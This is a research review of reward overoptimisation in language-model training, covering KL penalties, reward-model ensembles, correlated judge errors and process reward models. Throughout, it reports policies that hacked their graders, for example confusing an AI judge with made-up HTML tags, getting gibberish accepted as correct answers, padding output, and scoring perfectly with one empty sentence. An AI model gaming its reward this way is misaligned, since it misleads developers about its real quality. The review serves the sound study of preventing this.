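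Fu and colleagues' method, Preference as Reward (PAR), leaves the reward model unchanged but transforms its scores. It subtracts the score of a reference response and maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1, using the same function as the Bradley-Terry formula. A response that scores 1 point above the reference gets a reward of 0.73, one 3 points above gets 0.95, and one 6 points above gets 0.998. Early improvements still increase the reward substantially, but a policy gains almost nothing by raising an already high score.

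They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and several of these remedies, then had DeepSeek-V3 compare its responses with those from before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length. A score of 50% means no change. Ordinary training scored 0.1%, so the judge almost always preferred the earlier responses. PAR scored 70.8%, and rescaling rewards between their running minimum and maximum scored 67.0%. ODIN's reward model scored 0%, with responses about four times as long as before. ODIN's success elsewhere evidently depended on the training setup.

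Fu and colleagues attribute the bounded reward's benefit to steadier training. PPO relies on a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and extreme scores make its predictions unstable. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. The bounded reward doesn't seem to work by making the KL penalty more effective. Beta was 0.005 in this comparison, and in the exact solution of the RLHF objective, a reward gap of 1 at that beta multiplies the relative probability of two responses by $e^{200}$, so the penalty provides practically no restraint.

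PAR also did little to raise the peak win rate during training. It kept the win rate near that peak for longer, so the choice of when to stop mattered less. One of the four base models tested, Qwen3-4B, didn't collapse with or without PAR.

### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, became a common justification for training them without a KL penalty. It argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, whereas learning to reason at length changes the model so much that the restriction is "not necessary". It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, because reward models are prone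 to hacking.

The recipe scored 50% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's earlier method, which scored 47% with the same base model. The paper breaks down its improvement over ordinary GRPO into five changes, but removing the KL penalty isn't one of them. The result therefore shows that a model can reach a high score without the penalty, but not whether removing it helped.

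Others also dropped the KL penalty, often with little further argument. *QwenLong-L1* (2025) removes it to encourage exploration, and *UloRL* (2025) follows *DAPO* in removing it. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the models whose developers dropped it. They also cite a 2025 Kimi recipe that kept it for stability, unlike the Kimi recipes that Lambert describes.

DeepSeek used a KL penalty coefficient (beta) of only 0.001 for R1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. It also corrects GRPO's estimate of KL divergence. The usual estimate gives too much weight to tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference policy, which makes training noisy.

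*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) confirms that the commonly used version of the KL penalty doesn't push the policy in the direction the true penalty would. Some developers who found the penalty harmful may therefore have tested a faulty version of it.

### Anchoring when the reward is exact

Training without a KL penalty can go wrong even when answers are checkable. *APO* (2025) trained a model to reason about images with and without the penalty. Without it, the model learned faster and scored higher for most of the run, but then its reasoning declined as it drifted from the starting model. With the penalty, the model improved steadily and did better on general benchmarks, though its best reasoning score was lower.

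*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the KL penalty easily caused training to collapse, and that a beta of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. A penalty that small hardly affects which answers are best, so it probably helps by steadying training. It isn't much protection against reward hacking. The project's model left its thinking section empty, and when the developers added a reward for length, it padded its output with extra formatting tags.

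*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to keep some anchor. When answers are either right or wrong, any policy that is always right gets the maximum reward, even if it uses only one method for each problem. As beta approaches zero, the KL penalty selects the policy that keeps the starting model's correct answers in their original proportions. If the starting model solves a problem 10% of the time, 6% by one method and 4% by another, the selected policy uses those methods 60% and 40% of the time. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.3 nats. An exact reward therefore needn't move a policy far from the starting model on problems that model can already sometimes solve.

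Real training doesn't reliably find that policy. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO until its accuracy on new problems was about to decline. They then continued training from that checkpoint, with a KL penalty anchoring the model to it. With beta at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, accuracy still fell after a delay. With beta at 1, the model stayed stable but stopped improving. An estimator with unbiased gradients gave the same pattern, so a faulty estimate doesn't explain it.

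They blame two properties of the penalty. It penalizes the policy for writing things the reference policy rarely writes, but barely penalizes it for no longer writing things the reference policy often writes. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by two methods equally often. A policy that drops one of them has a KL divergence of only $\log 2$, or about 0.7 nats, which at a beta of 0.1 reduces the reward by 0.07 points. If the dropped method was the one that works on unfamiliar problems, losing it does far more harm than that small penalty reflects. A much stronger penalty discourages this, but also discourages every other change, including improvements.

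Their remedy uses a different form of anchor. They include a correct response from the earlier version of the model in each group of responses that the policy learns from, and they train a mixture of the two versions. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 15.2% to 18.1%, and from 28.1% to 34.5% with a newer base model. The gains on AIME 2024 were larger, but the researchers had used that exam to choose which version of each model to report.

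Lambert would call this decline ordinary overfitting, because the model did better on problems it had practised and worse on new ones. Huang, Wu and colleagues call it over-optimisation, but the reward was for a correct answer in both training and testing. The experiment therefore shows that a KL penalty is weak protection against overfitting, but it is weaker evidence of how well the penalty protects against a flawed reward.

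### The same models with two graders

Ackermann and colleagues come closest to separating the anchor's effect from the reward's. They trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, first with an exact check of the answer and then with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as judge. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy after training. Before training, it was 3.0% for the smaller model and 37.5% for the larger one.

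| Method | Exact check, 0.5B | Exact check, 1.5B | AI judge, 0.5B | AI judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the exact check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made almost no difference to the larger one's. With the AI judge, the larger model collapsed without a penalty and recovered most of its potential with one. The smaller model, when trained without a penalty, learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The larger model's results come from single runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap of more than 50 points is unlikely to be chance.

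Removing the penalty was therefore harmless, or even helpful, when the grader was hard to fool, but disastrous for one model when it wasn't. The table also shows that anchoring didn't fully make up for the judge's flaws, since training on an exact check with no penalty gave better results than any method of restraining a policy trained on the judge's scores.

Even when a task has a known answer, the grader can be easy to fool. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares ways of checking mathematical answers. A small model trained to verify them did well in ordinary tests, but after about 450 training iterations the policy had learned to get single symbols and gibberish accepted as correct. A rule-based check stayed accurate. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied training without known answers, in which a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of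 its own attempts. Models improved at first, then collapsed until they gave the same final answer to whole batches of different problems. Their method keeps a KL term, but its main defence is to stop training from adjusting the answer tokens directly.

For agents, the check is often only partly right. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trains agents to operate apps and websites by rewarding them for matching a recorded action. If the record shows a click on a menu, an equally good keyboard shortcut counts as wrong. The KL penalty was crucial in its experiments because it kept the score on recorded actions a better guide to whether the agent could complete real tasks than it was without the penalty.

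The case for an anchor thus depends on how easily a policy can exploit its grader, which doesn't divide neatly between RLHF and reasoning training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* trains on both kinds of reward in a single stage, using rules for reasoning and agent tasks and a reward model that applies written criteria for general tasks. It keeps the KL penalty as an option and sets its strength separately for each domain, which fits the evidence better than a universal penalty or none.

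## Do several reward models protect better than one?

Several reward models usually protect better than one, but mainly against errors that differ from model to model, such as those from noisy labels. Experiments have also found many errors that all the models share. A developer can't find these by comparing the models' scores, because the scores agree when the models share an error.

### Rules for combining scores

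The simplest way to combine several reward models is to average their scores. Suppose five reward models each give an honest answer a score of 3. One of them overrates citations, so an answer full of invented citations gets 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2. Its mean is 3.4, higher than the honest answer's 3, so a policy trained on the mean will learn to invent citations.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean with two more cautious rules. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, which is 2 for the answer with invented citations, so the honest answer wins. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

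$$R = \text{mean of the scores} - \lambda \times \text{variance of the scores}$$

The variance of 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2 is 7.84, so with $\lambda$ set to 0.5 the answer scores −0.52. But an excellent answer that only one model scored correctly could get the same five scores, so both cautious rules also steer the policy away from some good responses.

Taking the minimum score only makes sense if the models use the same scale. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so one model may score every response to a prompt 5 points higher than the others. That model would then almost never supply the lowest score, and the ensemble would work as if it had one fewer model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small penalty in training that keeps the average of the two scores in each comparison near zero.

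Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula. Imagine an adversary who can give some models' scores more weight than others, and who wants the combined score to be as low as possible. Moving away from equal weights costs the adversary $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal ones. With $K$ models and scores $r_1$ to $r_K$, the combined score is then

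$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

When $\beta$ is very high, the penalty for changing the weights keeps the adversary from changing them, and the formula gives the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

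Real scores may not follow a bell curve. Suppose eight of ten models give a response 4 and the other two give it 0, so the mean is 3.2 and the minimum is 0:

| Beta | Exact formula | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | −1.92 |

In the last row, the variance penalty produces a score lower than any of the ten models gave. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL penalty's $\beta$ for the adversary as well, which would give developers one fewer setting to tune. They acknowledge that the two values needn't be equal, and they report no experiments. They also calculate that a variance estimated from only five models has a typical error of about 71%.

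If all ten models had given the response a 4, every one of these rules would return 4.

### Noisy labels and a small KL penalty

Coste and colleagues used the same design as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. The gold model compared pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained five smaller reward models on the resulting preference labels. The five were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the examples. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels because human raters disagree with each other about that often.

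The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt and reward models of 44 million parameters. With clean labels, an ensemble raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model, whichever rule combined the scores. With flipped labels, the gain was about 75%, but taking the mean score led to overoptimisation, while the two conservative rules did not.

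Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, 20 times as large, and the policy then performed much worse. With an ensemble, a smaller KL penalty can therefore be enough, which leaves the policy more room to improve.

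With flipped labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew by about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. The mean evidently failed because the policy moved towards responses that some of the models overrated. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first four or five models, and the benefit persisted with more training data and with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the policy.

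This test favoured ensembles in one respect. The gold model both labelled the training data and graded the results, so any bias it had counted as true quality. That left random flips as the only wrong labels, and separately trained models may fit those differently. Real raters also make consistent mistakes, which every model in the ensemble can learn.

### Five pretrainings and the same bad habits

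Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human labels to test whether it matters how an ensemble's members differ. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs at each size differed only in random seed, which changed the starting parameters and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. A "pretrain ensemble" contained five reward models from different pretraining runs, and a "fine-tune ensemble" contained five from the same run.

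The 25 reward models had similar accuracy in ordinary tests but often chose different outputs. On Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of them each chose the best of 16 summaries, they made the same choice 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% of the time if they didn't.

The more varied ensembles gave better results. When the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, their choices beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tune ensemble and 90.0% with a pretrain ensemble. A larger T5 model did the grading. The gaps were wider in reinforcement learning, particularly with the smallest reward models. This table shows the larger model's average score for a chat assistant after training, with each ensemble using the mean:

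| KL penalty coefficient | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The pretrain ensemble let the policy move further before its quality fell, but quality still fell at the weakest penalty. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, weakening the penalty by the same amount raised the score in all three cases. One larger reward model can also substitute for several smaller ones. At its best setting, a single 770-million-parameter reward model reached 1.83, slightly above the best result from five 220-million-parameter models with different pretraining.

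These figures probably overstate how well every method works, because the grader was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated some comparisons with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data, as the grader. Ensembles still did better, but these comparisons showed more reward hacking.

The choice of combining rule mattered less than in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, though cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on summaries. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) likewise found that the mean of three models did about as well as a cautious lower estimate. The flipped labels in Coste and colleagues' experiments probably explain much of the difference,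 since flipped labels make the models disagree more and leave more errors for a cautious rule to correct.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the trained policies had picked up, and found several that even pretrain ensembles failed to prevent:

- The chat assistant learned to answer in lists. About 8% of responses in the preference data used this format, whether raters had preferred or rejected them. After training on the ensemble, the figure was about 50%.
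- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both.
- A model trained to write factually accurate news summaries made them shorter and left out numbers. A summary that states less has fewer chances to be wrong.

An ensemble's members tend to disagree about responses that are hard to rank given the training data. But they can all extend the same pattern to responses far from that data. If raters slightly preferred 40-word summaries to 30-word ones, five reward models may all give high scores to 80-word summaries that no rater ever compared. Because the models agree, a penalty for disagreement barely lowers those scores.

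Developers can try to design an ensemble so that its reward models disagree in useful ways. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) used an ensemble designed to counter length bias. The ensemble clearly beat DPO and a related method when the preference data favoured short responses, which was the harder case because the grading model favoured long ones. But developers need to know which bias to design against.

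### Averaging the models themselves

Running five reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by giving one model three output layers, and reports less overoptimisation than with a single output layer. But the three layers share the rest of the network, which limits how much their mistakes can differ.

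*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the reward models' parameters instead of their scores, which leaves a single model to run. The averaged model works because every reward model comes from the same pretrained model and fine-tuning changes each one's parameters only slightly. Averaging the parameters of unrelated neural networks would normally produce nonsense. The reward models differ in the order of their training examples, in settings such as the learning rate, and in which checkpoint of an earlier training stage they start from.

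Averaging parameters also changes which features the combined model relies on. In a simplified two-layer network, Ramé and colleagues show that averaging the models' scores gives each feature a weight equal to the share of training runs that learn it, while averaging their parameters gives it a weight equal to the square of that share. A quirk that 20% of runs learn falls from a weight of 0.2 to 0.04, but a feature that every run learns keeps a weight of 1. In an experiment with 25% of labels flipped, the parameter average memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the score average and was more accurate on new kinds of summary.

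The same mathematics implies that averaging would not reduce a bias toward length if every run learned it. WARM also requires its runs to share pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found limits an ensemble's variety. It can therefore remove the errors of individual runs with little compute, but it rules out varying the pretraining, one of the few known ways to reduce shared errors.

In Google DeepMind's summarisation experiments, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline in quality but didn't raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate. Ramé and colleagues compared WARM only with ordinary ensembles of two models, so their results don't show whether it would beat an ensemble of five. The language model that judged the summaries had also produced the training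 labels, so this experiment, like that of Coste and colleagues, couldn't detect a bias in the labels.

### How much is another judge worth?

A formula from survey statistics shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of adding judges, meaning reward models or language models that grade responses. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply it to ensembles. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of their mean score then has a variance of

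$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

The first term comes from each judge's own variance and shrinks as judges are added. The second comes from the correlation between judges and approaches $\rho$. Independent judges would have only the first term, so we can work out how many of them would be equally reliable:

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is 5/3, or about 1.7 independent judges. Twenty judges are equivalent to 1.9, and adding more can never raise the total above $1/\rho$, which is 2. Reducing the correlation helps much more than adding judges. At a correlation of 0.2, five judges are equivalent to 2.8, more than any number of judges at 0.5.

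Judges disagree less as their errors become more correlated. The expected variance between their scores is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(J-1)/J$, so five judges with a correlation of 0.9 disagree very little, even though averaging their scores barely reduces the error. A developer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would be most confident when the ensemble helped least.

Optimisation makes the remaining error more harmful. If $v$ is the variance of the mean's error and the errors are light-tailed, Afrin and Shihab prove that the mean score of the top-scoring response out of $K$ overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any offset that applies to every response to the prompt. For a single judge with a variance of 1, the limit is 2.63 at 32 responses. For infinitely many such judges with a correlation of 0.5, $v$ is 0.5, and the limit reaches the same value at 1,024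 responses. Actual errors may be smaller, but these limits suggest that harder optimisation can cancel an ensemble's benefit.

### When does averaging converge on the truth?

A theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple seems much more encouraging. In it, a developer trains $n$ reward models, averages their scores and finds the best policy for that average under a KL penalty. As $n$ grows, the policy's gold reward approaches that of the best policy for the gold reward itself. The bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many models halves it.

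The number of reward models needed depends heavily on the penalty. In the earlier example of the Apple bound, lowering the limit on the gap to 0.1 would take 14 models at a beta of 1, but about 3,000 at a beta of 0.5.

Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the judges can't be detected from their scores alone. Each score is the true quality of a response plus that judge's error. If the true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. For example, three judges might all give a padded answer 8 and a concise answer 6. The padded answer may really be worth 8, or it may be worth 5 and all three judges may overrate it by 3. More judges with the same bias would also give it 8, and we couldn't distinguish the two cases by combining the scores in any way.

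The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about errors. The Apple theorem assumes that, for every response, the errors of all the reward models that training could produce average to zero. The errors are then uncorrelated, and the formula's second term disappears. Afrin and Shihab allow the errors to have a common part. If training tends to produce models that overrate padding by 3 points, then by the Apple argument, averaging still converges, but to the best policy for a reward with that same bias.

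Monteiro Paes and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but they list this one as a limitation and leave systematic bias to future work. It is a strong assumption for RLHF, and the lists and padded summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found are direct evidence against it. The theorem is best read as a guarantee against the randomness of training, which is also mostly what ensembles have fixed in experiments.

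### How independent are real judges?

Afrin and Shihab measured the correlation among small open reward models from three families. A panel of four, covering all three families, was equivalent to about 1.5 independent reward models, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.55. Using the panel instead of a single reward model to pick the best of 32 responses reduced the overestimate of the chosen response's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 points for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The chosen responses improved less, with their shortfall from the best available response falling from 1.80 to 1.62 points and from 1.72 to 1.45, respectively.

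The true correlation may be lower than these figures suggest. Afrin and Shihab used another reward model as a stand-in for true quality, and they prove that random errors in a stand-in look exactly like an error shared by every judge.

An experiment on school arithmetic avoided that problem, because each answer was either right or wrong. A very small language model made 32 attempts at each of 120 test problems, and the judges were used to choose one attempt per problem. Picking the attempt with the highest mean score from five judges gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, about 3 percentage points more than single judges did on average. Perfect selection would have reached about 37%. Five other rules, including the minimum, a variance penalty and weights designed to allow for correlated errors, scored between 7.5% and 10.8%, and none was reliably better than the mean. Only about 3%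 of the attempts were correct, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference between rules.

Larger judges from different companies aren't much more independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the MNLI and SNLI tests, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct.

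| Test | Nine judges are worth | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, and that differences in question difficulty explain only a small part of the panel's shortfall from that figure.

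These tests exaggerate the problem in some ways. Kohli deliberately included many questions that people disagree on, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority answers. A developer also can't know in advance which judge will be best, and a panel avoids the risk of relying on a poor one. But the judges were also worth only 2.0 independent votes on RewardBench, where they pick the better of two responses, much as a reward model does. Several of these models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may be more similar to each other or less.

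Since the judges' own scores can't reveal a shared error, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an exact check or fresh human ratings. Another reward model is a poor substitute for either. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that they had kept out of the panels as stand-ins for true quality. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on arithmetic but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no exact check exists and RLHF is most useful. On those prompts, a response that one model ranked highly tended to rank low with the other.

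## Does checking the steps help more than checking the result?

Checking the steps helps developers choose good solutions and avoid rewarding right answers reached by faulty reasoning. But a learned step checker is still a reward model, and policies heavily optimized against one have raised its scores without solving more problems. Several proposed fixes add back a check of the result.

### How a process reward model works

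Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 18. Asked how many are left, a model writes:

1. 4 × 12 = 46
2. 46 − 18 = 30

Suppose a model's solution has two steps, 4 × 12 = 46 and 46 − 18 = 30. Both steps are wrong, because 4 × 12 is 48 and 46 − 18 is 28, but the errors cancel and 30 is the right answer. Outcome supervision compares 30 with the known answer and gives the solution full marks, so training makes such errors more likely. Process supervision marks the solution wrong at step 1.

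*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes outcome rewards from step-level rewards by when they arrive. An outcome reward is zero until the response ends, whereas step-level rewards arrive after each step and training maximises their total. If a model gets nine steps right and one wrong, step-level rewards show which step to change, while an outcome reward shows only that the answer was wrong.

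A process reward model is usually a language model fine-tuned to predict, after each step, whether the solution is still correct. The most direct way to get training labels is for people to read solutions and mark the first mistake. This is expensive, so developers often estimate the labels instead. As *MM-PRM* (2025) describes, a model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If 14 of 16 succeed, the step gets a label of 0.875. But this label measures how often the model reaches the right answer from that step, so a wrong step that the model easily recovers from also gets a high label.

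The developer must then turn the step scores into one score for the solution. Here are three ways of doing that, with made-up step scores between 0 and 1:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three good steps | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| One bad step | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| One bad step and five filler steps | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, then 0.9 five times | 0.10 | 0.2 | 6.5 |

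The good solution scores higher under the product or the minimum, but the bad solution with filler scores higher under the sum. This matters because reinforcement learning adds up rewards by default.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of supervising a model's steps with supervising only its final answers, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They measured its final-answer error, the share of problems it got wrong, and its reasoning error, the share of its correct answers that came with at least one wrong step. Human annotators judged the steps on 200 problems for each version of the model.

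Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem. A majority vote or a reward model then chose among them.

| Training | Selection method | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarding right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
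| Imitating human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training on outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training on process-model scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding the model for right answers produced about as many right answers as training it to imitate human solutions, but led to more faulty reasoning. In one case, the model correctly calculated that someone would use 12 face masks in two days, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day".

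The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, but its predictions matched human labels of the steps 85% of the time and labels based on the final answer only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other tasks a bad step can help, since manipulating users might raise their ratings. A chatbot trained on results is therefore less likely to learn a good process as a by-product.

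The table also exaggerates the harm of rewarding answers alone. The 12.4% reasoning error came from a model that began with only five worked examples in its prompt. When Uesato and colleagues started from the model that had imitated human solutions, rewarding right answers gave a reasoning error of 3.7% with the same selection method, so much of the difference came from the starting point. The annotators also disagreed a good deal, and the 3.8% in the last row could be as low as 0.5% or as high as 7.1%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to find a mistake. The differences among the last four rows therefore mean little.

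Six months later, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision. The study used about 800,000 human step labels and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. For each problem, a language model wrote 1,860 solutions and a reward model chose one. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. Its lead over both grew as the number of solutions rose. On 234 newer questions from science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%.

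The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions as the process reward model, but the process model's solutions were chosen to be informative. To make a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model in place of human annotators and trained small reward models on identical solutions. Process supervision produced the better reward model at every amount of data they tried. A little process supervision also did about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues, who had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, found so little difference between the two.

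Even this success for process supervision relied on known answers. Lightman and colleagues mostly asked annotators to label solutions that the current process reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. They estimated that choosing examples this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Developers can't find a process reward model's mistakes as easily on open-ended tasks, which have no answer key.

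Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision makes models safer as well as more accurate, because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They added that nobody knew how far the results would generalize beyond mathematics.

### Choosing a solution is easier than training on the score

*Let's Verify Step by Step* tested reward models by using them to choose among finished solutions. This is an easier test than training, because the model that wrote the solutions hadn't adapted to the reward model. Suppose one solution in a million is nonsense that the process reward model scores as perfect. A search through 1,860 solutions has about a 0.2% chance of including one. Reinforcement learning can make such solutions more common each time one appears, until the policy produces little else.

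Uesato and colleagues did train against step scores, but with limited optimization. At each step, the model wrote 96 candidates and the process reward model picked one. The model then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. They repeated this process for at most five rounds and kept the model from the round with the fewest wrong final answers. Choosing the round this way is a form of early stopping based on a trusted measure, so the results provide little evidence about longer training without one.

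DeepSeek tried process reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons:

- It is hard to say what counts as a step in general reasoning. A calculation has obvious lines, but an argument that doubles back on itself doesn't.
- Judging whether a step is correct is also hard. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
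- A learned step checker "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process.

DeepSeek still considered process reward models good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but judged that their benefits in training didn't justify the extra computation. It rewarded correct answers and the right format instead. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so step labels were not necessary for learning to reason at that level.

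The evidence that process rewards "inevitably" lead to hacking is weaker. DeepSeek published no measurements of its process reward models, and Gao and colleagues, whom it cites for the claim, studied reward models that score whole responses. *DeepSeek-R1* also says that its failed attempts don't prove the approach can't work. But DeepSeek had seen hacking in its own runs. When it trained R1 on general requests, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

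### What happens when a policy trains on step scores?

*Stop Summation* (2025) documents three ways in which policies exploited a process reward model, all resulting from how the training method handled steps. When training added up the step scores, the policy wrote more and more thinking steps and fewer steps that tried to solve the problem, because attempts could be wrong. Another way of comparing responses penalised those with more steps, so the policy put everything into one enormous step, which meant the steps could not be checked separately. In the third case, the policy wrote no solution at all. The reward model read from left to right, so it gave a meaningless opening a high score before it could take into account that nothing followed.

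The paper's main remedy is to base the reward on the lowest step score instead of the sum. In the table of made-up scores, adding filler then doesn't raise the reward. But an empty response has no bad step to lower its score, so the paper adds verifiable rewards for such cases.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, show what can happen without that addition. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME 2024, using only a process reward model's scores, and repeated the experiment with a second process reward model:

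| Process reward model | Reward after training | Accuracy | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Above 0.8 (from about 0.1) | At most 3–4% | Elaborate but flawed reasoning |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 within 100 steps | 0% | One empty sentence |

The Qwen run used the lowest step score as the reward, but this didn't help because the empty sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," contains no mathematical mistake.

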